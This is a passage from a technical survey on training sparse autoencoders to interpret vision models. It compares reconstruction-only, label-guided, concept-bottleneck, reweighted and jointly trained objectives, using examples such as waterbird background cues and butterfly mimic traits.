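| Sparrow on land | 0 | 0 | −1 | Landbird |

The model classifies the birds by their background. If 95% of the ducks are on water and 95% of the sparrows are on land, it is right 95% of the time, so the problem is hard to see from its accuracy.

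Suppose a dictionary has room for only one of the two features. Ordinary training keeps "water", because leaving it out gives a squared error of 16, compared with 4 for leaving out "duck". End-to-end training also keeps "water", because that feature alone preserves all four predictions. With a strong enough label loss, training keeps "duck" instead, because that feature matches the label on every image. A researcher would then find a duck feature that is easy to recognise and predicts "waterbird" perfectly, and might conclude that the model recognises ducks. But removing this feature from the activations changes none of the four predictions, while removing the water feature reverses the predictions for both pictures with water.

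ClasSAE keeps a reconstruction loss and thousands of features, so it would probably learn both "duck" and "water". Its matrix would still link "duck" to "waterbird" more strongly than "water". Training on the model's predicted classes instead of the true labels would partly fix this. "Water" would then have the higher PMI, because it is active on every image that the model classifies as a waterbird. But a cue can accompany the model's predictions without causing them, so ablation would still be needed.

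### Pulling images towards a class average

Chatzoudis and colleagues tried a simpler way of using labels, *prototype-aligned* training. They add a penalty for the distance between an image's sparse code $z$ and the average code $\bar{z}_c$ of its class:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + w\, \lVert z - \bar{z}_c \rVert^2 .$$

Chatzoudis and colleagues then steer CLIP with the new SAE as before, without labels at test time. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, accuracy rose from 64.52% with the ordinary SAE to 70.64%. The other five combinations of dataset and backbone changed by between −0.20 and +0.49 points. They write that the method improves on ordinary steering for all datasets, but accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet with B/32 fell slightly.

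The formula for steering suggests where the large gain comes from. If the penalty were so strong that every image of class $c$ had the same code, they would all have the same reconstruction $r_c$, and the steering vector would be

$$v = (\gamma - 1)(r_c - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) .$$

The encoder would then be a classifier trained on the labels, and steering would add its answer to CLIP's. This also predicts a poorer reconstruction, because the SAE would discard all differences between images of the same class. When $w$ rose from 0.1 to 2.0 on CIFAR-100, accuracy increased from 68.80% to 70.76% and the FVU from 0.34 to 0.57. (The paper gives these figures for B/16, although they fit its B/32 results better.)

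If the goal is to improve CLIP, the method should be compared with a linear classifier trained on the same labels. It is unsuitable for explaining CLIP because the penalty removes differences within a class that a researcher needs to see. If CLIP confuses some tractors with lawn mowers, for example, the researcher needs to see how those tractors differ from the others.

### Adding named concepts

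Labels can also name the properties a user cares about instead of the classes. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, first looked for gaps in an ordinary SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP ViT-L/14. They scored how well each feature matched a named concept, and how reliably turning it up made LLaVA name that concept. Only 18.8% of features were above average on both scores, close to the 17% or so expected if the scores were unrelated. A feature's interpretability is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output. The SAE also lacked 27–45% of the concepts in two lists made for ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet images.

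Their *concept bottleneck SAE* keeps the 30,000 features with the best combined scores, freezes them, and adds a new feature for each missing concept. The new part has three goals:

- It restores the reconstruction quality lost by deleting features.
- Its encoder matches the concept scores that another CLIP model, ViT-B/16, gives the image.
- Its decoder writes the concepts in a form that the concept encoder can read back from the reconstruction.

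For LLaVA-1.5, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability from 0.198 to 0.261. Most of the gain comes from deleting weak features, since the retained features alone average 0.238 and 0.263. The added features are more interpretable than the retained ones, at 0.323, but slightly less steerable, at 0.231. Their main benefit is that users can have a feature for a concept the SAE missed.

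Kulkarni and colleagues tested the features by steering LLaVA and an image generator, with strengths set to 50. The results don't show whether CLIP uses the concepts when it classifies a photograph. The targets also come from a different model, so a new feature may represent what ViT-B/16 recognises in a picture even if ViT-L/14 treats it differently.

### Giving some errors more weight

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the aim of reconstruction in place and weight each coordinate of the error:

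$$L = \sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

Cui and colleagues' reason is that some coordinates mix more features than others. Suppose two features contribute to one coordinate with opposite signs and strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The coordinate then holds 0.2, and an SAE recovers the first feature at 0.2 and misses the second. They prove that, in their simplified setting, an ordinary SAE fully recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. They recommend giving less weight to coordinates that mix many features. On a small language model, this raised the automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points.

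Their vision test used a ResNet-18 they had pretrained without labels. When training the SAE, they gave more weight to coordinates whose highest values came mostly from images of one class. They then scored the SAE's features by the same kind of class consistency. The features improved on this score, which is unsurprising because the labels were used for both the weights and the evaluation. The test also didn't involve any classifier's decisions.

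The weights could come from the model instead. Just before a linear head, with a fixed normalisation scale, a small reconstruction error $e$ produces a KL divergence of about

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_c p_c \Big( w_c \cdot e - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\, w_{c'} \cdot e \Big)^2 ,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. This is also a weighted squared error. It ignores errors that raise all logits equally and penalises those that change the differences between likely classes. At this layer, end-to-end training is therefore a form of reweighting in which the classification head supplies the weights.

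### Training the transformer and the sparse layer together

A more radical option is to put the sparse layer into the ViT and train both on the classification loss. According to Braun and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had to train a language model's weights along with their sparse codes to get adequate performance. In such a ViT, the sparse code could be the head's only input, so no reconstruction error would bypass the features. If the sparse layer came just before a linear head, each logit would be an exact sum of the features' contributions.

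The drawback of joint training is that it changes the ViT's weights, so the features explain a new model. Two models with 85% accuracy can disagree on up to 30% of images if they get different images wrong. Even where they agree, one may recognise hens by the comb and the other by the feathers. This doesn't matter if the new model replaces the old one, but joint training can't explain a model already in use. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features.

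Some designs are intermediate. DN-CBM, a method that Kulkarni and colleagues discuss, leaves the backbone unchanged and trains a new linear classifier on an SAE's features, so the explanation applies to the new classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* keeps the SAE fixed and updates the image encoder, so the result is also a different model from the original CLIP.

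### The case for leaving the task out

Labels can only help with distinctions that someone has already made, but researchers often want an SAE because they don't know what the model has learned or what is unusual about their data. A dictionary trained without the task can include cues that nobody thought to label.

Some of the best examples of harmful cues come from SAEs trained without the classification task. Joseph and colleagues trained theirs for reconstruction and sparsity and found features for blond hair and written words. Kim and colleagues used only a reconstruction loss and a loss against dead features, and found the graffiti feature that misled the model about freight cars. Prototype-aligned training might have hidden that feature, since it pulls the codes of freight cars with and without graffiti together. ClasSAE might have kept it and linked it to "freight car", but a matrix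 of classes cannot label the feature as graffiti or mark it as a false cue.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested how much known structure an SAE finds without labels. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch activations from ImageNet, then looked for features that matched the objects labelled in another dataset, ADE20K. They measured each match by average precision, which is one if a feature ranks every patch of an object above all other patches. A ReLU SAE had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3 for 26% of the object classes, compared with 8% for principal component analysis and 3% for *k*-means clustering. The best SAE reached 58%. It combined TopK with *Matryoshka* training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself.

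The comparison with principal components slightly favors the SAE, because its 16,384 features offer more chances of a good match than a few hundred components. But the *k*-means baseline, with as many clusters as the SAE had features, did even worse. The choice of backbone mattered even more. With the same kind of SAE on Perception Encoder, a ViT trained on images and text, only 9% of the classes had a match, even though the FVU was lower (0.12 instead of 0.21, with twice as many active features).

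The method also worked on more specialised images. On photographs of fish, seven of ten labelled body parts had a matching feature, with common parts easier to find than rare ones. The hardest test used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly photographs without labels. Only afterwards did they use the names of the subspecies, to rank features by how well they separated three pairs of mimics. The ranking score was

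$$2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right| ,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images and $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the probability that a random image of one subspecies activates the feature more than a random image of the other. A score of one means perfect separation.

In all three pairs, the top feature corresponded to a trait biologists already use, such as the hindwing fringe or the position of a red patch. For each pair, three to five of the top five features corresponded to such traits. In one case, the *H. melpomene* image with the highest activation turned out to be a mislabelled *H. erato*, an error the SAE helped to expose. Training the SAE on labels would have pushed it towards fitting that error.

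Beattie and colleagues describe these results as rediscovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work. A co-author judged whether the butterfly features matched known traits, so a blind check by outside experts would be stronger evidence. The study also examines what DINOv3 represents rather than what a classifier does with it, so a feature may reveal a real difference between two butterflies that a given classifier does not use.

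The argument for discovery is stronger against training an SAE on labels than against training it to match the model's outputs. If a model relies on graffiti, training an SAE to preserve its outputs favors keeping the graffiti feature. But the SAE may lose features that the current head ignores. Zero-shot CLIP might ignore a watermark that a new head would use, and a dictionary fitted to the zero-shot outputs wouldn't reveal it. That is a good reason to keep a dictionary trained without a task when the backbone serves many tasks.

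### Which objective suits which purpose

| Purpose | Training objective | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find unexpected cues, biases or structure | Reconstruction only | Whether ablating a candidate feature changes the model's margin |
| Explain the decisions of a frozen classifier | Reconstruction, then a short fine-tune on its outputs | Later activations, ablations in the original model and other random seeds |
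| Find or edit known classes | Reconstruction and class labels | The model's own logits, especially on images it gets wrong |
| Edit a concept missing from the dictionary | Reconstruction and added concept features | Whether the feature works at ordinary strengths |
| Build a new classifier that decides through sparse features | Joint training, or a new head on the SAE's features | The new model's accuracy and whether people understand the features |

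A milder way to adapt a dictionary is to choose training images that suit the task. Joseph and colleagues, for example, trained some SAEs on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, still with a reconstruction loss. This leaves more of the dictionary for features of those images without favouring the ones that distinguish the labels. If the SAE is trained on raw activations, removing the dominant component first may also help.

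A researcher could explain a frozen ViT by training one SAE on reconstruction, then fine-tuning a copy of it on both reconstruction and the ViT's outputs. The two SAEs start from the same features, so they are easier to compare than two SAEs trained independently. Features that grow stronger in the copy are good candidates for ablation in the ViT. Features that disappear may be irrelevant to the current classifier, but the original SAE still contains them for use in another task.
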